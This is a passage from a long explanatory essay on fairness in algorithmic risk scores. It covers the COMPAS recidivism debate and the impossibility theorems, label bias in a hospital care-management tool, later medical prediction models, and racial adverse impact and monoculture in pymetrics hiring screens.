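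Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the same data and found that the gap in false positives persisted among defendants with few or no prior offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of white defendants of being flagged as high risk. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7. The adjustment assumes that each year of age has the same effect on the odds. If age matters most among young defendants, and Black defendants are younger on average, some of the remaining gap could be due to age rather than race.

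### Northpointe's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased and argues that a score means the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own figures support this, since police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants with medium or high scores and 59% of the white ones. Chouldechova also found COMPAS to be roughly calibrated by race, meaning that at each score from 1 to 10, about the same share of Black and white defendants were rearrested.

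Within each risk category, police rearrested Black defendants slightly more often than white defendants, so the scores slightly understated Black defendants' relative chance of rearrest. A judge correcting for this would have to treat Black defendants more harshly.

Calibration by race does not guarantee calibration for other groups. In the Broward data, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar problem in *Ewert v. Canada*, which concerned risk tools that nobody had validated for Indigenous prisoners.

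Northpointe also criticised ProPublica's choice of samples. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that only one of its analyses included people with less than two years of records, and that this analysis used a method designed to account for time. But Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a mistake in the two-year files. ProPublica had kept people with less than two years of records only if they had reoffended.

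The mistake put too many reoffenders in the files, which inflates the base rates and the predictive values. It should affect the error rates much less, because ProPublica calculated the false positive rate only among people who were not rearrested and the false negative rate only among people who were. The central finding of unequal error rates therefore probably holds, although the exact base rates are doubtful.

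### Why both sides can be right

Suppose a tool performs equally well on two measures for two groups of 1,000 people each. In each group, 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend, and it fails to flag 40% of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
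| Everyone whom the tool flags (60% of whom reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| People whom the tool flags wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Four in ten flags are wrong in both groups, so the group with more reoffenders has more wrong flags as well as more correct ones. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

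The same steps work for any numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the predictive value, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's equation:

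FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. These four rates are linked by an equation that holds for any set of figures, including ProPublica's. If white defendants had the same predictive value and false negative rate but Black defendants' base rate of 51%, their false positive rate would be 38% instead of the actual 23%.

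A court could still equalise any one of these rates by letting another differ more. Chouldechova calculated that for Black defendants to have the same false positive rate and predictive value as white defendants, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%. She thought it might be better to let predictive values differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group, because small differences in predictive value allow a wide range of error rates.

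*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. It considers three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of people with a score of 30% reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not.

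The proof is short. Call the average score *x* for people who reoffend and *y* for people who do not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*. With base rates of 50% and 30%, this gives two equations:

- 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5
- 0.3*x* + 0.7*y* = 0.3

Their only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means everyone who reoffends has a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%. Unless prediction is perfect, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The result applies to any method of scoring, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's estimates would not avoid it.

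More accurate predictions can reduce the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats the combined departures from calibration and from equal average scores as a fixed "unfairness budget". The budget is larger when the score is less accurate or when group and outcome are more strongly linked. COMPAS could be much more accurate. In ProPublica's analysis, it rated a defendant who reoffended as higher risk than one who did not about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

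Base rates might also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that predictive values and error rates can all be equal across groups if people adjust their behaviour to the rule. Chouldechova's equation implies that an imperfect tool could achieve this only by making the groups' base rates equal. That is easier to imagine for a published lending rule than for COMPAS, since defendants cannot respond to a formula they have never seen.

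### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The mathematics shows that a court must choose between measures of fairness, but it doesn't determine which one matters more. A judge can use predictive value to estimate how likely a defendant with a high score is to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that such a person gets a high score anyway.

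Chouldechova calculated that if courts gave a longer sentence to everyone with a medium or high score, the racial gap in average sentences among people who do not reoffend would equal the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With Broward's rates and an extra 12 months, this is 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months more for Black defendants. Among people who do reoffend, the gap would be about 2.4 months. In this example, a score calibrated by race still leads to a racial disparity in punishment among people who behave the same way after their arrest.

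*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that comparing error rates is a poor way to detect discrimination. Suppose a court knows everyone's true risk of reoffending, which is either 20% or 60%, and detains everyone whose risk is 60%. Group A has 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk people, and group B has 500 of each. The court detains 80 of the 720 people in group A who would not reoffend, or 11%, and 200 of the 600 in group B, or 33%. Group B's false positive rate is three times as high, even though the court judged everyone's risk correctly and applied the same standard to everyone.

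To equalise the rates, the court could detain 200 of group A's low-risk people, 160 of whom would not have reoffended, or release 333 of group B's high-risk people, about 200 of whom would reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the underlying problem infra-marginality. A group's error rate depends on how risk is distributed across the whole group, while unequal treatment would show up in the risk threshold the court uses to detain each group's members.

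They prefer a single cut-off based on the costs and benefits of detention. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%, whatever their race. They add that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so releasing riskier Black defendants would often endanger other Black people. But detention also harms the defendant's community, and they accept that greater social harm from detaining Black defendants could justify a separate cut-off.

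Philosophers have also objected to treating unequal error rates as proof of bias. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes an example by Beigang in which the same trial system convicts innocent Muslims at a higher rate than innocent Christians in one county and at a lower rate in another. By that standard, the system would be biased against both religions.

These arguments show that unequal error rates alone do not prove unfair treatment. COMPAS could still be unfair, because the arguments assume that the court knows people's true risk. COMPAS estimates risk poorly, and the records used to check it contain arrests rather than crimes, a problem that Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge.

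They also explain why calibration, the basis of Northpointe's defence, is a weak guarantee of fairness. Suppose 20% of the borrowers in a neighbourhood default, but half of them have a 5% risk and the other half a 35% risk. If a bank looks only at the neighbourhood and gives everyone a score of 20%, its scores are calibrated. But if it lends only to people with scores of 10% or less, it refuses everyone, including the half with a 5% risk. A bank could avoid lending in Black neighbourhoods this way by deliberately ignoring income and credit history.

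### The price of equal treatment

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that the safest way to detain equal shares of each race, or to equalise false positive rates, is to use a different risk cut-off for each race. A court might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6, so two defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of their race. Without either requirement, the rule that prevents the most crime for a given cost of detention uses one cut-off for everyone.

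They then estimated from the Broward data that detaining equal shares of Black and white defendants would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and that 17% of the people detained would be low-risk. They used arrests as a stand-in for crimes and counted every violent crime equally.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the cost of fairness is overstated, but first they make two empirical claims about COMPAS. The first is that Black people's risk scores are 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. They got these estimates by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of people, matching Black people with similar people of other races, and using a machine-learning method called a causal forest. They conclude that race causes the higher scores.

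The article's tables make this conclusion doubtful. The article says that it controls for criminal history, but the variables listed do not include prior arrests or convictions, only others such as sex, year of birth, marital status and legal status. Without that information, the methods cannot separate the effect of race from the effect of a longer record. The list does include the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the risk scores and could hide part of a racial gap.

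The percentages may also be wrong. The published estimates are 0.12 to 0.19, for a score that runs from 1 to 10. If the estimates are in score points, as the size of their standard errors suggests, Black people's scores were higher by less than a fifth of a point, or 3% to 5% of the average score of about 3.6. The data also mix the three kinds of COMPAS score in equal parts, so a third of the scores concern missed court dates rather than crime.

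### A copy more unequal than the original

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's second claim is that AI models amplify bias. They trained a logistic regression, a common type of model, on the COMPAS data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to be labelled high-risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The impact ratio, where 1 would mean equal treatment, fell from 0.48 to 0.38.

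The footnote implies that the ratio of 0.48 compares high-risk labels. An impact ratio normally compares favourable results, which here are low-risk labels, so the article is wrong to measure 0.48 against the common standard of 0.8. In ProPublica's two-year sample, the ratio for low-risk labels is 41% divided by 65%, or 0.63, which is also below 0.8 but closer to it.

The model was trained using scores that COMPAS had already given to people in Broward County, which ProPublica had obtained, as labels. Northpointe has not released the data it used to develop COMPAS. The result therefore shows that a copy of COMPAS was more unequal than COMPAS itself, but it cannot show whether COMPAS is more unequal than the arrest records behind it.

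A cut-off alone can produce this widening. In the earlier example, where the two groups' estimated risks were 12% and 6%, the tool flagged everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai may still be right that amplification happens often, because many tools sort people into high and low risk. The size of the amplification will depend on the tool and the cut-off.

### What the fairness constraints changed

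To test how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained some models to label the same share of each group low-risk, a condition called demographic parity. They trained others for equalised odds, meaning that false positive and false negative rates are the same across groups. They compared the predictions with records of who reoffended, after processing the data to reduce the problem Barenstein had found.

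The error labels in their tables are confusing because the text defines a positive prediction as high risk, but the numbers make sense only if it means low risk. Otherwise the ordinary model would have labelled 87% of non-Black people and 65% of Black people high-risk, the reverse of the pattern everywhere else in the article. The table below uses plain descriptions instead. It covers 621 Black people and 623 others, and compares each constrained model with its own ordinary model.

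| Model | Labelled high-risk: Black / others | Wrongly labelled high-risk: Black / others | Reoffenders missed: Black / others | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 218 / 82 | 63 / 27 | 107 / 124 | 74% |
| Demographic parity | 14 / 9 | 2 / 1 | 250 / 171 | 66% |
| Ordinary model | 296 / 135 | 96 / 45 | 62 / 89 | 77% |
| Equalised odds | 156 / 63 | 27 / 12 | 133 / 128 | 76% |

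The model with demographic parity treats the groups almost equally by labelling hardly anyone high-risk. It misses about 95% of reoffenders in both groups, and its overall accuracy is barely better than the 65% that a court would get by calling everyone low-risk. The result is a poor test of what a court would lose by treating the groups equally, since a court could also reach parity by labelling the same moderate share of each group high-risk.

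The equalised odds result is better evidence for their case. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, even with rearrest as the measure. The gap in false positive rates narrowed from 17 percentage points to 5, although the rates were still 7.5% for Black people and 2.7% for others. But the constrained model labelled about half as many people high-risk. It wrongly labelled 102 fewer people high-risk and missed 110 more reoffenders. Someone who cares equally about both errors would consider this a very small loss, but someone who thinks a missed reoffender is much worse than an unnecessary detention would not. A higher cut-off for everyone might also have had much the same effect.

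The article finds a similar trade-off in mortgages, using an earlier study by Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai. A fairness constraint raised the model's approvals of Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and of other applicants by 6%, but false positives increased by 362%. The model had learned from lenders' past decisions, so a "false positive" was someone the model approved but a lender had turned down, not someone who had failed to repay. The increase therefore does not show how much money lenders would lose.

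### When accuracy about arrests is the wrong goal

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's case depends more on what accuracy means than on these models. Courts want to prevent crime, but a model can only learn from arrests, which are a proxy for crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a fairness constraint that lowers Black defendants' scores may make predictions of rearrest less accurate but predictions of crime more accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that a constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than the bias in arrests.

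This is a sound answer to anyone who measures the harm from a fairness constraint by rearrests alone. Whether it applies to COMPAS depends on how biased the arrests are. If Black and white defendants in Broward County actually reoffended at the same rate, police would have to catch Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as white reoffenders to produce base rates of 51% and 39%. That is possible, since police solve only a minority of crimes (Chouldechova quotes national figures of 46% for violent crime and 19.4% for property crime). But nobody has measured the ratio in Broward, so a fairness constraint could correct too little or too much.

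The evidence of bias is strongest for drug arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. Their evidence for violent crime is weaker. They note that Black people make up a smaller share of those convicted of violent crimes than of those arrested, but they still made up 39% of those convicted in 2006, about three times their share of the US population. Because convictions may also be biased, this figure doesn't show how much violent crime each group commits, but it also doesn't support the view that the rates are equal.

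Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting only arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by police bias. That would bring the label closer to what judges most want to know. But violent rearrests are rare, so a model has fewer examples to learn from. In ProPublica's study, only 20% of the people whom COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime were arrested for one within two years.

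## Records from tools in use in health care and hiring

Researchers can check COMPAS scores only against arrests, but hospitals keep better evidence, including diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure, so researchers can check whether two patients with the same risk score are equally ill. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this for a commercial tool that a large American hospital used to choose patients for extra help. They had the tool's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict and the patients' later health, a combination outsiders rarely see.

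### A tool that predicted bills instead of illness

The extra help was a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complex health problems dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals ration them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. This hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

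The tool did not use race as an input, though some clinical formulas do. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It was trained to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the following year. The developer reasoned that sicker people need more care, which costs money, so a high predicted cost should indicate a high need. This reasoning fails if equally sick people receive different amounts of care.

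Suppose two patients both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. The first sees several specialists and has $10,000 in medical bills in a year. The second can't easily get time off work, misses appointments and has $8,200 in bills. A model trained on many such pairs will learn to rank patients like the second below patients like the first, which accurately reflects their bills but not how sick they are.

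In the hospital's records, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor, and that discrimination and Black patients' lower trust in the health system also play a part.

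The table compares Black and white patients with the same risk scores.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The tool was roughly calibrated by race for cost, and Northpointe had relied on the same kind of calibration to defend COMPAS. Yet at the cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Calibration on a proxy therefore guarantees nothing about the quality the proxy stands for. The researchers could measure the gap between cost and illness here, unlike the gap between arrests and crime.

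A diagnosis depends on seeing a doctor, and if Black patients' illnesses were more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Laboratory results showed the same pattern as the diagnoses. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

### What a different label changed

To estimate how many Black patients the tool had passed over, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

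No working tool could be expected to reach 46.5%, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a tool has to predict. A second experiment gives a better idea of what was achievable. The researchers used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict, then looked at the 3% of patients each model rated highest.

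| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so the better label depends on the programme's purpose. The vendor's choice was understandable, since the programmes are partly meant to save money and most of the industry also predicted costs. But according to the evidence, such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase some other costs, such as primary care, which favours a label closer to illness.

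Doctors did little to correct for the tool's racial bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same scores. If it had picked the patients predicted to be sickest at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

The vendor then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The vendor and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training method, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The inequality in access to care was still in the data, but most of its effect on the scores disappeared once the developer stopped treating spending as need. This is strong evidence both that a neutral-looking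 tool can reproduce an inequality in society and that developers can prevent much of it. The 84% figure applies only to the scores, and does not measure how many more Black patients hospitals went on to enrol.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to this case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a tool identifies. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict cost and adds the distance from each patient's home to the nearest clinic as an input. People who live far away get less care, so the new input improves the cost predictions. But it also lowers the ranking of sick people who live far away, so adding information can make a tool trained on a label like cost worse at identifying patients who need care.

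Some systems still use spending as the label because their purpose is to predict it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, uses such predictions to adjust its payments. Past underspending on a group can therefore lead to lower payments for its care. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) tested two remedies using data on 4.4 million people. One constrains the formula while it is being fitted, and the other adjusts its predictions afterwards. Both met fair spending targets for racial and ethnic minorities without worsening the payment system's overall fit.

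### Later studies of hospital tools

The Obermeyer study describes one tool as it was more than ten years ago, before its vendor began to change it. Hospitals now use many other tools. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI connected to their patient records, and about three-quarters of those hospitals had evaluated at least some of their models for bias. Studies of more recent tools have not found the same pattern, but they used weaker measures of illness.

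Many hospitals try to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home, so that they can give those patients more support. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, applied three common scores to 10.6 million hospital stays in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. As with COMPAS, false positive rates were higher for Black patients and false negative rates were higher for white patients. On the face of it, the tools favoured Black patients, because a high readmission score brings extra help, whereas a high score in court can lead to a defendant losing their freedom.

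One of the scores, LACE, predicted an unplanned return to the hospital after 18.6% of Black patients' stays in Maryland and 12.9% of white patients' stays. The actual rates were 12.8% and 11.1%. The tool therefore overstated the real gap, an error that would tend to give Black patients more support.

The label is again a problem, because it records who returned to hospital rather than who needed to. A patient who becomes seriously ill at home and can't get back counts as a success. Wang and colleagues warn that differences in error rates may reflect how people use health care, or gaps in that care, as well as faults in the model. The differences also varied between hospitals, so a statewide average may not describe any one hospital. Because the team calculated the scores from old records, the study can't show what hospitals did with the scores.

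In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in live use. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes, and 731 American hospitals were using it by August 2025. Over 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, it gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who did not between 82% and 92% of the time. Its accuracy in each group was closely related to how common sepsis was in that group, and the team found no major further difference by race.

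This is evidence against the idea that every widely used medical tool serves Black patients badly. Its weakness, which the team acknowledges in general terms, is that patients counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture, such as a blood sample to test for bacteria, and given antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counted as not having it.

By this definition, sepsis was much rarer among Black patients. The study's figures imply a rate between 45% and 61% of that for white patients, depending on the health system. The groups may have differed in age or in their reasons for coming to hospital, which could explain the whole difference. But if doctors had missed more cases of sepsis in Black patients, both the model and its test would have missed them too. The study had no check on the doctors comparable to Obermeyer and colleagues' check of bills against laboratory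 results.

### How pymetrics screened job applicants

Hiring records have an even larger gap, because an employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Researchers can still compare how often a tool recommends each group. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues did so in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), using 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics, the company that screened the applications, supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

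Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games, designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. The company built its models in a few steps:

1. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role played the games. Their results became the examples of what to look for.
2. The company drew random profiles from its database as examples of everyone else.
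3. A training program looked for patterns of play that separated the staff from the random profiles.
4. The finished model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. Employers could still consider the rest, but with about 2,400 applications per position, they probably rejected most of those remaining applicants without having a person review them.

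No names, photographs or postcodes went into these models, but the label was whether someone already worked for the employer, which depends on its past hiring. Suppose 45 of the 50 employees are white, and white and Black people differ slightly, on average, in how they play one of the games. The model may then give higher scores to people who play the way white people tend to, whether or not that has anything to do with the job. Nobody has shown that this happened at pymetrics, but it is one way a game about balloons or memory could come to favour a racial group.

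The company pymetrics knew its models could produce differences between groups and tried to remove them from every model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of the models and found that the training process did constrain them to avoid a large gap between groups.

### The four-fifths rule

As a rule of thumb, American regulators see a sign of what the law calls adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's (an impact ratio below 0.8) and the difference is statistically significant. Such a result can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the job requires the selection method.

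The table applies the rule to all the pymetrics applications together.

| | Recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 58.3% | 1 |
| Hispanic applicants | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian applicants | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Every group passes comfortably. The rule would flag the rate for Black applicants only if it fell below 46.6%, which is four-fifths of 58.3%. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar analysis and also found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

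The four-fifths rule compares only how often people are selected, so a tool can pass it while making more mistakes about one group than another. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a 2026 review, reports that Lucas and colleagues used the records of 112,077 patients to test four models that predict who will return to hospital after bowel cancer surgery. Error rates differed significantly between racial groups in every model, but all four passed the rule when Black patients were compared with white patients.

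### The same rule, one job at a time

The guidelines behind the rule were written for an employer filling a particular job. Pymetrics served 156 employers with 1,746 positions, so Bommasani and colleagues applied the rule to each position separately.

Small numbers make this harder. Suppose that 100 white and 40 Black people apply for a job, and the model recommends 60 of the white applicants and 18 of the Black ones. The rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.75. To see whether chance could explain the gap, one first calculates the overall rate, which is 78/140 or 55.7%, and then divides the gap by its standard error:

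*z* = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.557 × 0.443 × (1/100 + 1/40)) = 1.6

The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so this position would not count. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* would be 5.1 and the position would count.

Testing hundreds of positions also produces some false alarms. The researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 positions before correcting for this, and the table gives the results after the correction. It covers only applicants who reported their race, and only positions with enough such applicants to analyse.

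| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions analysed | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Recommendations the group would have gained there at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

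The positions with adverse impact were more popular than most, so they received about a quarter of Black people's applications despite being only about a tenth of positions. Almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The total for Asian people in the last row is larger only because they submitted about five times as many applications.

Black people sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions where they were disadvantaged. They would have needed 11,513 more recommendations to match the selection rate of the most selected group, an average gap of 29 percentage points. If such gaps had arisen by chance, they should have affected white applicants about as often as Black applicants, but they affected white applicants in only four positions.

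### How pooling hid the gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the research team, explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Averaging the two makes the tool look fair. Opposite gaps do cancel out in this way, but a gap can also slip under the threshold without any job that favours Black applicants:

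| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse job | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.83 |

The finance job fails the rule badly, but adding a job with no gap brings the combined ratio above 0.8. Such dilution probably explains more of the pymetrics result than opposite gaps cancelling out, because few positions clearly disadvantaged white applicants. The pooled figures still showed a gap of almost six percentage points, but pooling had made it small enough to pass.

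Combining positions by type of work hid the problem almost as much. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group that failed the rule, with impact ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on ten or fewer positions.

This affects how regulators should audit hiring tools. New York City requires bias audits of them under a 2021 law, and lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to combine these data. A vendor with results like those of pymetrics could pass an audit of the combined data and still supply dozens of employers with models that fail the four-fifths rule. Auditing each position would catch more of these models, although it would provide little evidence about jobs with few applicants.

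The company's attempts to remove bias may have failed for a related reason. A developer can equalise selection rates only among the people it tests a model on, and the people who later apply for a particular job may differ from them. This is a guess, because the researchers could not see how pymetrics developed each model.

The summary's claim that these tools "increase racial bias" also goes further than the evidence. To show an increase, the researchers would have needed to know whom the same employers selected before they used pymetrics. The nearest comparison is an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. They found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That is not far from the 10.6% for pymetrics, but the two percentages can't show whether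 the tool made hiring more or less equal, because the experiment measured how employers treated equally good résumés, while the pymetrics figure compares real applicants who may have differed in other ways.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, all of them may reject the same person. Applicants could take the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, and the company reused the results for every position they applied to during that time. In 42 cases, different employers shared the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was automatically rejected by the other. A lawsuit against Workday, another company that screens applicants for many employers, raises similar concerns.

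Bommasani and colleagues compared how often people were rejected from every position they applied to with how often this would happen by chance. If decisions are independent, the probability of being rejected every time is the product of the rejection rates. With a 42% rejection rate at each position, that is 0.42⁴, or about 3%, for four applications and about 0.02% for ten. In the records, 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected every time. Rejection rates vary between positions, so the researchers used each position's actual rate. They still found more repeated rejection than expected by chance, however many applications people had made.

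Few applicants could have faced this repeated rejection, because about 84% applied to only one pymetrics position. Just 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% amounts to about 21 people. The study also doesn't break down repeated rejection by race, so it doesn't show that Black or Asian applicants were rejected everywhere they applied more often than others.

The excess over chance also does not prove that a shared vendor caused the repeated rejections. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate may fail everywhere even if every employer decides separately. The researchers tried to address this by using the fictitious applications to 108 companies as a comparison, since repeated rejection there was close to what chance predicts. But Kline and his colleagues had designed those applications to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because it removed the differences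 that might lead independent employers to reject the same people.

A simulation avoids part of the problem by estimating what would happen if people applied more widely. The team had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so nobody was rejected by every model. In a more realistic version, people applied only to positions that had attracted similar applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

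### Whether a shared algorithm excludes more people

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the danger of shared algorithms has been exaggerated. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs at different firms. Ten will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. If the firms all use the same ranking, the first hires the top applicant, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. Someone turned down by one firm can still be hired by another, because the competition changes as other people are hired.

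Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who also worked on the pymetrics study, sees a harm at an earlier stage. In her view, applicants whom a screening tool rejects everywhere never get a chance, because no human considers them. She thinks they could reasonably object if a cheap alternative, such as adding some randomness to each firm's screening, would give more applicants a chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, especially if they never find out, though they concede that it can bring encouragement or interview practice.

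Their argument about numbers is convincing, since screening software doesn't change how many people a firm needs. But racial bias concerns who is left without a job, and their answer to that depends on how the algorithms behave. If nothing is known about the algorithms, a shared algorithm is no more likely than a mixture of algorithms to exclude an entire racial group. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, sharing one is worse, because a mixture might give someone from each group a job. If none is that biased, only a mixture could exclude a whole group, through an unlucky combination of rankings.

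Using a variety of algorithms helps most when they disadvantage different groups, so that their biases offset each other. But the pymetrics models had adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions and on white applicants in four, even though the company trained them on different employers' staff. If other vendors' tools show the same pattern, replacing one vendor with several would do little to help Black applicants.

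Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to find and remove. The pymetrics study supports the claim that it could be easier to find. Because a single company held comparable records from 156 employers, researchers could see a pattern that no applicant, and perhaps no employer, could have noticed. But they needed the company's consent, and a critical study may make other vendors less willing to give theirs.

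### What the hiring records leave out

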